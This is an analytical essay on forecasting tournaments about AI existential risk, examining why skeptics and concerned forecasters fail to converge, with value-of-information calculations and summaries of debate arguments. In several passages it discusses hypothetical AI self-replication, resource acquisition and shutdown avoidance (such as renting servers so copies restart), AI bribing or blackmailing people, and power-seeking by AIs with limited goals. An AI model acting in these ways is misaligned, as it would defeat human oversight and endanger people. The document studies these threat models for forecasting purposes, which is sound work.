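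Suppose that 100 forecasters entered the tournament putting the risk below 1 percent, and that 20 of them would change their minds if they heard a good case for concern. If the tournament persuaded 15 of those 20, the researchers would then be recruiting from the remaining 85, only five of whom were open to persuasion. A group of eleven would usually include one such person or none, whereas a group recruited before the tournament would have included about two.

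The researchers probably didn't lose many persuadable people this way, because the tournament doesn't seem to have persuaded many superforecasters to worry more. Their median fell during the tournament, and few participants in either group changed their minds. The researchers may have lost some persuadable people by choosing skeptics with unusually low forecasts. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38 percent in 2022, while the skeptics began the 2023 study at 0.1 percent, even though their question also counted some outcomes short of extinction.

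Choosing people for their extreme answers can also make them seem persuaded when they haven't been. An extreme answer is usually due in part to a slip or a passing mood, so the same people tend to give milder answers when asked again. The researchers reduced this problem by asking the skeptics for new forecasts at the start of the 2023 study and measuring change from those.

The choice of participants matters more for what Matthews wanted to explain, which was why people in general can't agree about the dangers of AI. Most people have never spent 80 hours on the question. If two of them disagree only because they have read different articles, they might agree after a weekend of reading, and researchers looking for people with strong and lasting disagreements would never pick them. The AI experts in the 2025 survey who knew little about safety research may disagree for this reason. The 2023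 study tested selective exposure among people who still disagreed after a lot of exposure to the arguments, and theirs was the disagreement it was least likely to explain.

### Whether participants were looking for confirmation

In their journal article on the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, that participants searched for confirming evidence as "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded".

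If this is true, Matthews is still right that the camps' problem was not a lack of material, but his premise that the exercises equalized exposure is false, because participants did not give all the material equal attention. Colin and Ruth have the same reading list, but Colin may skim the chapters on why AI is hard to control and read the one about failed predictions twice, so the two of them take in different things.

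People had little reason to be careful about 2100. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubted that refining a forecast of 0.4 or 3 percent was worth the effort for a tiny amount of money or credibility. The Brier scoring rule supports his doubt. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3 percent scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.4 percent scores 0.000016. That difference is more than 600 times smaller than the difference between forecasts of 70 and 20 percent on a question where the event happens. Even a forecaster who expected to be graded in 2100 would therefore gain almost nothing by refining the forecast.

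Alexander thought that at some point one has to trust sensible people with good records to be honest even when nothing rewards them for it, and he did not conclude that the participants were biased. A lack of feedback gives people the opportunity to look for confirmation, but showing that they did so requires evidence about how they behaved.

Karger and colleagues rely on two patterns among the people most worried about AI: this group made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and it overestimated how much other people worried about the long term.

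The first pattern is what one would expect if the worried participants were looking for confirmation where it was safe to do so, but also if they sincerely thought that AI progress was exponential. Suppose that some measure of AI's influence stands at 100 today. Colin expects it to rise by 3 points a year, and Ruth expects it to rise by 3 percent a year. Their forecasts for five years from now are close, at 115 and 115.9, but their forecasts for 75 years from now are 325 and 918. Ruth's long-range forecast is extreme and her short-range one is ordinary, though both rest on the same assumption. Karger made this point to 80,000 Hours when he explained why worried and unworried participants had given such similar short-range forecasts. He said it is very hard to tell a flat line from an exponential curve near the beginning.

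Whether forecasts become more extreme for later dates also depends on the scale. In 2022, the experts' median forecast for AI catastrophe was 0.34 percentage points above the superforecasters' for 2030 and almost 10 points above it for 2100. But it was 35 times as high for 2030 and less than six times as high for 2100, and the gap in log-odds fell from 3.6 to 1.8. This shows that the gap between two groups can widen in percentage points while narrowing in log-odds, but it doesn't directly test the journal article's claim, which is about the strongest believers rather than the typical expert.

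The overestimates of other people's worry are also hard to interpret. They could come from a wish for confirmation or simply from having worried colleagues. The skeptics' estimates would help separate these explanations. If skeptics underestimated other people's worry by about as much, on both short-range and long-range questions, the cause would probably be a general habit of treating one's own circle as normal. If the mistake appeared only on long-range questions, where feedback is distant, a wish for confirmation would seem more likely.

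A larger difficulty is that both patterns concern only people who thought the risk was high. The superforecasters didn't move towards the experts either, so if looking for confirmation explains why the gap lasted, it has to explain their behavior too.

Accuracy on short-range questions doesn't settle whether the persistent gap counts against selective exposure. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on questions that have since resolved and their beliefs about existential risk. If the worried participants were careless reasoners in general, they should have done worse. But if people become careless only when no one will check, as the explanation holds, they should still forecast well on short-range questions, just as they would if the disagreement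 were honest.

The 2023 results don't fit well with the idea that participants mainly looked for news that confirmed their views. Three concerned participants lowered their forecasts because of news that made their own side's fears less likely to come true. If they had mainly wanted support, they could easily have found it in the spring of 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. The idea could still be partly right, since someone can notice a major change in public policy and overlook many smaller developments.

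The researchers also arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. Karger and colleagues had already named slow accuracy feedback as an obstacle to forecasting existential risk in their March 2022 proposal, yet the institute expected the two sides to converge. If slow feedback had clearly implied that people would keep their positions, the researchers who knew most about it should have predicted that. In the article they claim only that the failure to converge is "less puzzling" on this view and that the two patterns are consistent with it. That seems right, but the patterns are also consistent with two groups of honest people who started from different assumptions.

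A better test would be an experiment in which researchers give people a mixed library of articles about AI and record which ones they open and how long they spend on each. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would forecast something that will be known in six months, and the other half would forecast the same thing for 2060. If distant feedback makes people look for confirmation, those forecasting 2060 should spend more of their time on articles they already agree with. If the camps differ only in their starting assumptions, the date should make little difference to what they read.

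## Which near-term events would change each camp's mind

The camps might disagree about 2100 because they expect different things to happen much sooner. If so, they should roughly agree on what an event would mean but disagree about how likely it is, and events by 2030 should resolve some of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this idea by searching for cruxes. From about 250 suggestions, they chose 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for hour-long ones.

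For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen, and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The researchers did not ask what participants would think if the event *didn't* happen, because the other answers already determine this. Write C for the crux and U for the catastrophe. Then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

and therefore

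P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Yael, a concerned participant, put the probability of the catastrophe at 22.9 percent. She gave one crux a 31.5 percent chance of happening and said she would raise her estimate to 30.5 percent if it did. So if it doesn't happen, she should lower her estimate to (22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) / 0.685, or 19.4 percent.

The formula can also show that a person's answers are inconsistent. If someone forecasts a 0.1 percent risk, but gives a crux a 10 percent chance of happening and would raise their forecast to 5 percent if it did, their answers imply a current forecast of at least 0.5 percent. The researchers dropped thirteen answers, about 2 percent of the total, because they were incoherent.

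These forecasts concern what participants would learn from an event, which may differ from what the event would cause. A participant might expect a new AI law to reduce the danger but still become more worried if Congress passed it, because something alarming had probably happened first. The questions could be read either way, but the researchers think most participants included this kind of indirect evidence.

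### Putting a number on a crux

Value of information (VOI) is the expected change in one person's forecast from learning the answer to a question. The researchers measured the change with the logarithmic score, which gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they assigned to whatever happened. If someone moves from p to q, and q is the better-informed probability, the expected improvement in their score is

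D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. VOI is its average over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than a move from 15 to 18 percent.

The most informative question possible would be a crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe was coming. In base-10 logarithms, which match the study's figures, its VOI is 0.24 for someone at 25 percent and only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1 percent, who is already nearly sure of the answer. To compare the camps, the researchers therefore also expressed each VOI as a percentage of this maximum. They gave two examples:

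| Starting forecast | Chance of the crux | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | about 5% |
| 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | about 9.5% |

The weighted average of each person's two later forecasts equals their starting forecast. For the first person, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0, and for the second, 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0.

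At least half of the people in each camp had at least one question that was about this informative. That result counts only each person's most informative question out of more than thirty, mostly answered in ten minutes. If the answers contain a lot of random error, the top question will tend to be one that error made look important.

### The most a skeptic can expect to move

Coherent forecasters can't expect their forecasts to rise or fall on average, which limits how much skeptics can expect any near-term event to move them. A skeptic who now puts the risk at 0.1 percent can assign at most a 10 percent chance to putting it at 1 percent or higher in 2030, because a 10 percent chance of 1 percent already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent. In general, someone whose forecast is p can assign at most a p/q chance to it later reaching a higher value q.

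A skeptic could put the chance of reaching 1 percent as high as 10 percent only if their forecast would otherwise fall to zero. If they expected to be at 0.05 percent when nothing alarming happened, that chance could be only about 5 percent.

The events that would alarm the skeptics most were therefore bound to be events they thought unlikely. These are the medians for three of them:

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' probability | Skeptics' forecast if it happens |
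|---|---|---|
| AI causes a disaster, then a larger one within three years | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% |
| An AI changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% |

The first question required at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, followed by at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. A "yes" on any of the three questions would raise the median skeptic's forecast at least tenfold. But an event that would change a forecast this much can still have a low value of information (VOI), because VOI also depends on how likely the event is.

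### What each camp was waiting to find out

The strongest cruxes for the two camps were mostly different. The percentages here are each camp's median share of the maximum VOI.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and stay at war for a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
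| Most people who have studied it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

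Most of the concerned group's top questions were about alignment. Both groups gave a theoretical solution a 5 percent chance. If there were one, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25 to 2 percent, but the skeptics' would not change, perhaps partly because a panel chosen by the concerned side would have decided whether the solution counted. The skeptics cared more about lethal technology and about AIs caught seeking power, which makes sense for people who doubted that AIs would want to kill everyone or be able to.

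Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that investigating one camp's uncertainties would often do little to persuade the other. They ranked questions by value of information (VOI). The replication question came third for the concerned group, excluding a question about 2070, and eighth for the skeptics. Ranked by share of the maximum VOI, it would have come second for the skeptics. The camps' interests overlap more on that measure, but still only on this one question.

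With so few participants, the order of the questions could easily depend on who happened to take part. The researchers checked this by repeatedly drawing eleven people at random from each group, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and ranking the questions again. For the concerned group, the question about alignment researchers almost always ranked near the top. For the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the samples, but the order of most of the rest was largely noise.

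### Popular questions that hardly mattered

Six questions had a VOI of zero for the median member of each camp. One was whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030. More than half of the participants in each camp thought this question had little to do with the risk, although people who debate AI often treat faster growth as an early sign of transformative technology. Some pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without advanced AI. The most informative question for the concerned group was whether growth would exceed 15 percent in a single year, but it covers the period to 2070, so it offers little help to anyone who wants an answer by 2030.

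The other five were whether AI would write review articles and hit apps by itself, whether the US government would require testing before an AI's release, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and two questions about instrumental convergence. The last two are surprising, because both camps thought instrumental convergence was important. The questions' wording seems to have been the problem. One required four peer-reviewed demonstrations, which Ume, a concerned participant, thought would not be very difficult to produce. Wesley, also concerned, thought the question depended so much on who was judging that he called his answer "essentially meaningless even for a flash forecast".

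Impressive feats by AI also made little difference to the forecasts. One question was whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20 percent if this happened and 23.75 percent if it didn't. The skeptics' median was 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The skeptics gave such a solution a 20 percent chance, compared with the concerned group's 10 percent, so their lack of worry didn't depend on expecting AI to be bad at mathematics.

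A reported change of zero doesn't prove that an event is irrelevant, because a forecaster who rounds to the nearest five points will report no change if their estimate would move by only one.

Participants may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because policymakers and the public were taking AI more seriously. Some answers also changed when participants had more time. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median went up to 37 percent if AI caused two escalating disasters. When participants spent about an hour on the question, it went down to 17 percent instead, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Perhaps some used the extra time to consider how governments would react. Either way,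 a VOI based on a ten-minute answer is a rough guide to what someone would do in 2030.

### Waiting for one's own side to change its mind

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the strongest crux for each camp was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five alignment researchers: Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If three of them said their estimates had halved, the group's median would drop to 6 percent, and if not, it would rise to about 32 percent. The skeptics' question was about the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, whose median for extinction had been 0.38 percent. If that median reached 5 percent by 2030, the skeptics' own median would be 1 percent, and otherwise 0.02 percent.

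The other side's opinions mattered much less. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their minds at all and two would become less worried. Gus, a skeptic, said the researchers thought very differently from him, and that his response would "depend on why they are changing their mind". The concerned group gave somewhat more weight to superforecasters' opinions than the skeptics gave to those of alignment researchers.

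Participants might follow their peers because a change of mind suggests that the peers have learned something, or because they want to conform. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, but say they can't yet separate the two.

Peers probably influenced some of the skeptics, but the size of this crux doesn't show that they did. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters from the tournament the question was about, so whatever persuaded the median superforecaster to say 5 percent would probably persuade many of them directly. Suppose Colin and his friends all say they would worry if an AI disabled a power grid. If Colin later learns that his friends are worried, he can infer that something like this has probably happened, but he would have become worried anyway when he read about it.

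As a follow-up, researchers could ask Colin to imagine that his friends have changed their minds and that he has read all their reasons and found them weak. If he treats their opinions only as a sign of new evidence, most of the effect should disappear. If he still expects to move nearly as far, he is either conforming or trusting their judgment over his own. Asking for some forecasts in public and others in private would help separate these two explanations, since people have less reason to conform in private.

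These cruxes are less useful than they look because they show that the skeptics could imagine being persuaded, but not what would persuade them.

### The crux the camps shared

Value of discrimination (VOD) is the expected change in the disagreement between two people from learning the answer to a question. The researchers measured disagreement by adding the divergence in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a), which simplifies to

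disagreement = (a − b) × [log-odds(a) − log-odds(b)]

This is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, so it combines the two scales used earlier to measure convergence. Then

VOD = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer

The researchers calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. A positive VOD means the pair's views should end up closer together.

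The best question by this measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This question was the strongest shared crux for 49 pairs, counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together, while the next-best question was the strongest for seven.

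Blake, a skeptic, and Yael were the median pair:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 5.00 | 1.13 |
| If an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 5.29 | 1.60 |
| If none does by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 4.81 | 0.92 |

Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent. The researchers combined these into 22.2 percent by taking the geometric mean of the odds. At that probability, the expected disagreement is 1.07, about 5 percent lower than now. They describe this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, but that figure comes from applying the 5 percent reduction to a different scale. Averaging the gaps in percentage points directly gives 21.7. In log-odds, the expected reduction is less than 2 percent.

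The best crux the participants found would be expected to close about one point of a gap of nearly 23 points. On either scale, the gap between the camps' medians narrowed by a larger proportion during the eight-week study.

Blake and Yael would both become more worried after a finding and less worried without one. A finding would push them further apart, but the expected gap between them still shrinks because the finding probably won't come, and Yael would then be somewhat reassured.

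Yael shouldn't expect her forecast and Blake's to converge. If the event she is waiting for has a 31.5 percent chance of happening, as she believes, the expected gap between them stays at 22.7 points. If it has a 15 percent chance, as Blake believes, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. Blake expects convergence because he thinks the event probably won't happen.

Under the averaging rule, a crux can reduce the expected gap between two people, in percentage points, only when they disagree about how likely it is. If they give it the same probability, each one's average later forecast equals their current one, so the average difference between them can't change. This makes a great crux hard to find for people who are far apart, because they would have to agree about what an event means and disagree strongly about whether it will happen.

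The same reasoning explains why some questions should widen the disagreement between the camps. Riley, a concerned participant whose estimate was 30 percent, gave a 20 percent chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's estimate would fall to 15 percent if they did and rise to 33.8 percent if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic whose estimate would stay the same either way, thought the change only 1 percent likely. On the combined probability, their disagreement should grow by about 10 percent, because Claire considers the news that would reassure Riley much less likely than Riley does.

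The camps' medians for the replication question don't show how much forecasters disagreed about what a finding would mean. Xander would add ten points to his forecast because the finding would suggest that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Zoe, also in the concerned group, would be slightly reassured that evaluators were good enough to catch it. The skeptic James noted that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that people would probably respond by working harder on safety.

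The skeptics may also have underestimated how much they stood to learn from the replication question, if the concerned group is right about how likely the finding is. When the researchers recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each event, that question rose from eighth place to second.

### Where the question stands in late 2026

As of October 2026, the replication question could resolve as "yes" at any time if an evaluator reaches the necessary conclusion, but it can't resolve as "no" until its deadline at the end of 2030.

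That conclusion has to cover all three abilities, shown in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, that would be relevant evidence, but it alone would not settle whether the agent could pay for its own computing power or survive a determined effort to remove it. The evaluator decides what counts as "effective", and if evaluators disagree, a panel tries to determine what most of them believe.

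The shutdown requirement is especially open to interpretation. A model might meet it by renting servers from several companies, so that a new copy starts whenever someone deletes an old one. A stricter evaluator might require the model to hide inside well-defended data centers, which is much harder. Blake and Yael could watch the same test and disagree about whether their best crux had resolved.

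The question can affect forecasts before anyone resolves it. Suppose Yael thought a finding was equally likely at any point before the deadline. If half the time passed without one, her probability that it would still come should fall from 31.5 to about 19 percent, and her forecast of catastrophe from 22.9 to about 21.5 percent. Her forecasts should fall less if she had expected the finding to come late, as someone who thinks AI is improving quickly probably would.

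The skeptics' strongest crux can't be resolved before 2030, because it depends on surveying the tournament's superforecasters again that year. The concerned group's strongest crux could be resolved sooner, but only if at least three of the five named researchers say that their estimates have halved.

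## What the camps disagree about once they understand each other

The skeptics forecast a low risk even though they expected AI to keep advancing. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely it was that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic said 90 percent and the median concerned participant said 88 percent.

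They disagreed much more about what such AI would do to the world. The median skeptic gave a 2 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year by 2070, and the median concerned participant gave 43 percent. The highest forecast from a skeptic (11.2 percent) was below the lowest from a concerned participant (15 percent). Compared with the concerned participants, the skeptics also thought it about five times as likely that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or they had agreed to hold back.

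### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. Any of these outcomes counted:

- people use AI to cause human extinction
- an AI causes extinction intentionally
- an AI causes extinction unintentionally
- misuse or misalignment of AI halves the human population
- misuse of AI pushes average human well-being below 4 out of 10
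- misaligned AI, or an accident with AI, pushes well-being that low

The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these outcomes in the next thousand years at 40 percent and the median skeptic put it at 30 percent, but the two groups expected them at very different times.

| | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least one before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
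| At least one between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The totals of 40 and 30 percent come from the last row. Medians for separate questions don't have to add up, and the skeptics' three periods sum to 39.6 percent, almost the same as the concerned group's 39.

Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the camps disagree less over longer periods and broader outcomes. But these are two separate changes to the question, and the broader outcomes did most of the work:

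| | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 5.3 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 1.9 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 0.4 |

About 70 percent of the reduction comes from adding outcomes while keeping the date at 2100. Most of this part reflects the camps having different outcomes in mind rather than agreeing. For an AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12 percent and the skeptics' was 0.02 percent. For people misusing AI in a way that makes life miserable, the skeptics were more worried, with a median of 4 percent against 2. The medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to over 40 percent of the concerned group's 35 percent, but less than 1 percent of the skeptics' 7.6 percent.

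Over the extra nine centuries, the pattern of the skeptics' forecasts becomes clearer. Their risk works out at about 10 percentage points per century until 2100, 12 in the following century, and only 2.4 per century after that. So they too expected a dangerous period that eventually passes, but one lasting well beyond 2100. Pascal, a concerned participant, had guessed during the debates that skeptics thought the risk stayed roughly constant from one century to the next. On the medians, he was wrong about a fairly important point, even after weeks of discussion.

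The camps disagreed even more about when AI would displace humans as the main force in events and have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045. The skeptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad, so these dates are not simply forecasts of disaster.

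### From capable AI to dominant AI

The skeptics expected machines to beat us at nearly all mental work by 2100 but not to take charge until 2450, which seems odd. To understand the gap, the researchers called three skeptics and read the group's written reasons. Some skeptics thought the last few percent of tasks might take the longest, as with self-driving cars. Others cited Moravec's paradox, that machines often find abstract reasoning easier than physical skills such as walking or grasping, and thought an AI would need those skills to gain power over physical resources. They also expected businesses to adopt new technology slowly. Many of the futures they described had no moment of takeover. AI might remain a tool, like the internet, or gradually merge with humanity.

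The concerned group's best reply was that AI would soon do AI research. Xander argued that a company could run millions of copies of a model like GPT-4 for the amount it had spent on training. If the copies were as good as human researchers, the company would have the equivalent of top scientists at a small fraction of the usual cost, and the copies would then improve themselves.

Two skeptics answered Xander. Kim pointed out that Google could afford many more AI researchers and chose not to hire them, so the returns couldn't be very high. This doesn't really answer Xander, because a researcher who isn't worth a large salary may be well worth a few cents. Dean's objection was better. He doubted that OpenAI had the chips to run millions of copies constantly, and he thought chipmakers probably couldn't increase production even fivefold. A human-level AI might design a better chip factory, but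 building it would still take years. Xander's scenario therefore depends on the AI researchers getting much more out of existing chips, and nobody in the exchange could show whether they would.

The camps also disagreed about whether AI would need robots to cause extinction. Ash, a skeptic who had seen how hard it is to keep machines running, thought most extinction scenarios unlikely without a huge advance in robotics. Quentin, from the concerned group, replied that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

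### Harmful goals

Skeptics argued that an AI could have many different goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Blake, for example, asked who in their right mind would hunt down every last cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have a use for the resources people live on, an argument known as instrumental convergence.

Eve, a skeptic, cited an objection by Andrei Plakhov of the Russian technology company Yandex. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns the planet into paper clips. Plakhov argued that no engineer would set such a goal, because engineers use regularization, which builds a preference for simple, modest solutions into the goal. The real instruction would be closer to "make plenty of paper clips by June without spending much", with little or no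 reward for going further. An AI with that goal might steal or evade taxes, but it would have no reason to end the world.

Wesley, from the concerned group, cited a paper with a mathematical result showing that AIs with limited goals can still have reasons to seek power. Suppose an AI gets the maximum reward for making a million paper clips and has a 99 percent chance of succeeding. If taking over the local power station would raise that chance to 99.9 percent, it has a reason to do so, even though it has no use for more than a million paper clips. Eve was not persuaded. She said the paper never mentioned regularization, and that the bad behavior seen in real systems was just shortcut-taking. A large enough penalty for using resources would indeed keep the AI in the example away from the power station. Stella, also concerned, thought such constraints were hard to get right. She added that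 somebody would eventually build an AI with an unlimited goal, and that the limited ones might be too limited to stop it.

By the end, Eve and Wesley had narrowed their disagreement but not resolved it. Plakhov had already conceded that a badly instructed AI might steal and injure people. Wesley thought the same behavior in a far more powerful system could cause humans to lose control of the world, while Eve thought a catastrophe of that kind would require something different.

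Disagreement about an AI's goals can't explain most of the skeptics' confidence, at least in Gus's case. He put the chance that a superintelligent AI would aim for extinction at 15 percent, and thought a few other skeptics would find that high. Getting from 15 percent to something like 0.1 percent requires strong reasons for confidence besides the AI's goals.

### Finding the last survivors

Some of the disagreement was about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Claire, a skeptic, mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea. Ike noted that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at subsistence level. Skeptics thought nuclear war or an engineered virus might kill most of humanity but would leave survivors in such places.

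Pascal replied that an advanced AI could delay its attack and spend years making itself popular and the economy richer, until hardly anyone lived out of its reach. Kim objected to scenarios like this because an AI strong enough to exterminate humanity has little to fear from it, while an AI with good reason to fear humans is more likely to fail. This is a good argument against the idea that an AI would exterminate humanity in self-defense, but it doesn't apply if people die as a side effect of something else the AI is doing, as many species have died out because of humans.

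In one exchange, forecasters on both sides said their views depended partly on how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. Pascal asked Flint, a skeptic, whether he would change his forecast if he believed an AI could do it with less than 0.1 percent of its resources. Flint said this would sway him, and Claire thought it might matter too, since people leave most ants alone but might not if getting rid of them took so little effort. Pascal said his own forecast would change if he became convinced that extinction would always be difficult for any AI.

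He then tried to work out how rich an AI would have to be. If AI made the world economy grow by 15 percent a year for 30 years, the economy would be 66 times larger, and he thought causing human extinction would still take more than 0.1 percent of the AI's resources unless the AI invented something radical. At 30 percent a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times larger, and he thought it would fairly likely take 0.1 percent or less. The argument about remote villages had therefore come to depend on how powerful AI will get and how soon, which the camps had already failed to settle.

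### Whether people would respond in time

James, a skeptic, compared society to an immune system. He thought people would react if an AI did something alarming, so a minor disaster wouldn't necessarily make him more worried about a major one. Riley, from the concerned group, replied that the world had come close to nuclear war several times and had handled climate change badly. He also thought a company might knowingly accept a small chance of catastrophe for a much larger chance of enormous wealth, since it would keep the wealth but share the harm with everyone else.

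James also noticed that the forecasts might depend on each other. Part of the reason he wasn't worried was that safety researchers were worried and therefore working hard on the problem. They might be worried partly because people like him weren't. He found it "interesting (and perhaps unwise)" that he trusted them to succeed more than they trusted themselves.

If James is right, persuading the skeptics could change the risk. If people believed a forecast of 0.1 percent, they might take fewer precautions and make the risk higher than forecast, whereas if they believed 20 percent, they might take more and make it lower.

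Blake was less confident in human precautions than his forecast suggested. On a call with Wesley, he said that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient and that he didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how someone with those doubts could put the risk at one in a thousand.

### What counts as the normal case

That call came closest to the source of the disagreement. Wesley compared humanity to the driver of a car whose accelerator is stuck. He couldn't say exactly how the driver would die, but he expected a crash, and he wasn't reassured that there hadn't been one yet. Blake said a crash wouldn't surprise him either, but that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like forecasting a crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. He suspected people choose this century because they happen to live in it.

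The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a million possibilities that nobody had thought of. Wesley replied, "Why does the complexity save you?" He saw no reason to assume that nearly all the unpredicted outcomes would leave humans alive.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humanity would go extinct within a lifetime, because humans had survived for so long. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would survive alongside smarter machines, given what humans had done to other species.

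The choice of which past cases to count can greatly change a forecast. Suppose Colin and Ruth both estimate the risk with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of times something has happened, adds two to the number of times it could have, and divides the first by the second. Colin counts 2,000 centuries of human history with no extinction and gets 1/2,002, or 0.05 percent. Ruth counts an invented sample of 18 large mammal species, four of which died out after humans arrived, and gets 5/20, or 25 percent. They know the same facts and use the same rule, but their estimates are 6.5 apart in log-odds, more than the 5.8 between the real camps at the start of the study.

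Neither has to be certain about which comparison is right. Here is what they would forecast if they mixed the two:

| Weight on the comparison with other species | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 20% |

The first and last rows match the camps' final medians. On these numbers, someone who gave the comparison with other species only a 10 percent chance of being the right one would forecast a higher risk than any skeptic in the study. This makes the skeptics look overconfident, but they can reasonably reply that even if AI is to us as we were to the mammoths, it still has to be built, get out of control and wipe us out by 2100. If the comparison implied a 1 percent risk by then instead of 25 percent, a skeptic could give it a weight of 7 percent and still forecast 0.12 percent.

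The skeptics distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Blake quoted a researcher who said that in most fields you can check a theory by observation or mathematics, but that you can't do either for AI risk. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments in college to be wary of them. Wesley denied that the argument for danger is long. He said that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, that they seem to be making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want.

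I think Wesley is right that the case for *worry* is short. But reaching a number like 20 percent takes most of the steps that the skeptics distrusted. The skeptics' forecasts rely on untested theory too, since nobody has observed how society responds to a superintelligent AI.

### The same dispute on a podcast

Participants might have been less open about their values than about their forecasts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for value conflicts in interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast* instead. They used language models to break the guests' statements about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, including unstated ones. The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and identified the underlying causes of each disagreement.

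| Type of root disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whether many good AIs could contain a bad one | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Whether AI will improve gradually | 25.7% |
| Factual | Whether past technologies always prompted countermeasures | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Whether an outcome is good or bad | 11.1% |

Disputes about definitions make up the remaining 4 percent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects gradual progress that leaves time to fix mistakes, while Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible and that there would be no second chance. Koçak and colleagues call the central tension "design versus emergence", meaning whether AI is a product whose behavior its makers can anticipate or a process that develops in ways they can't.

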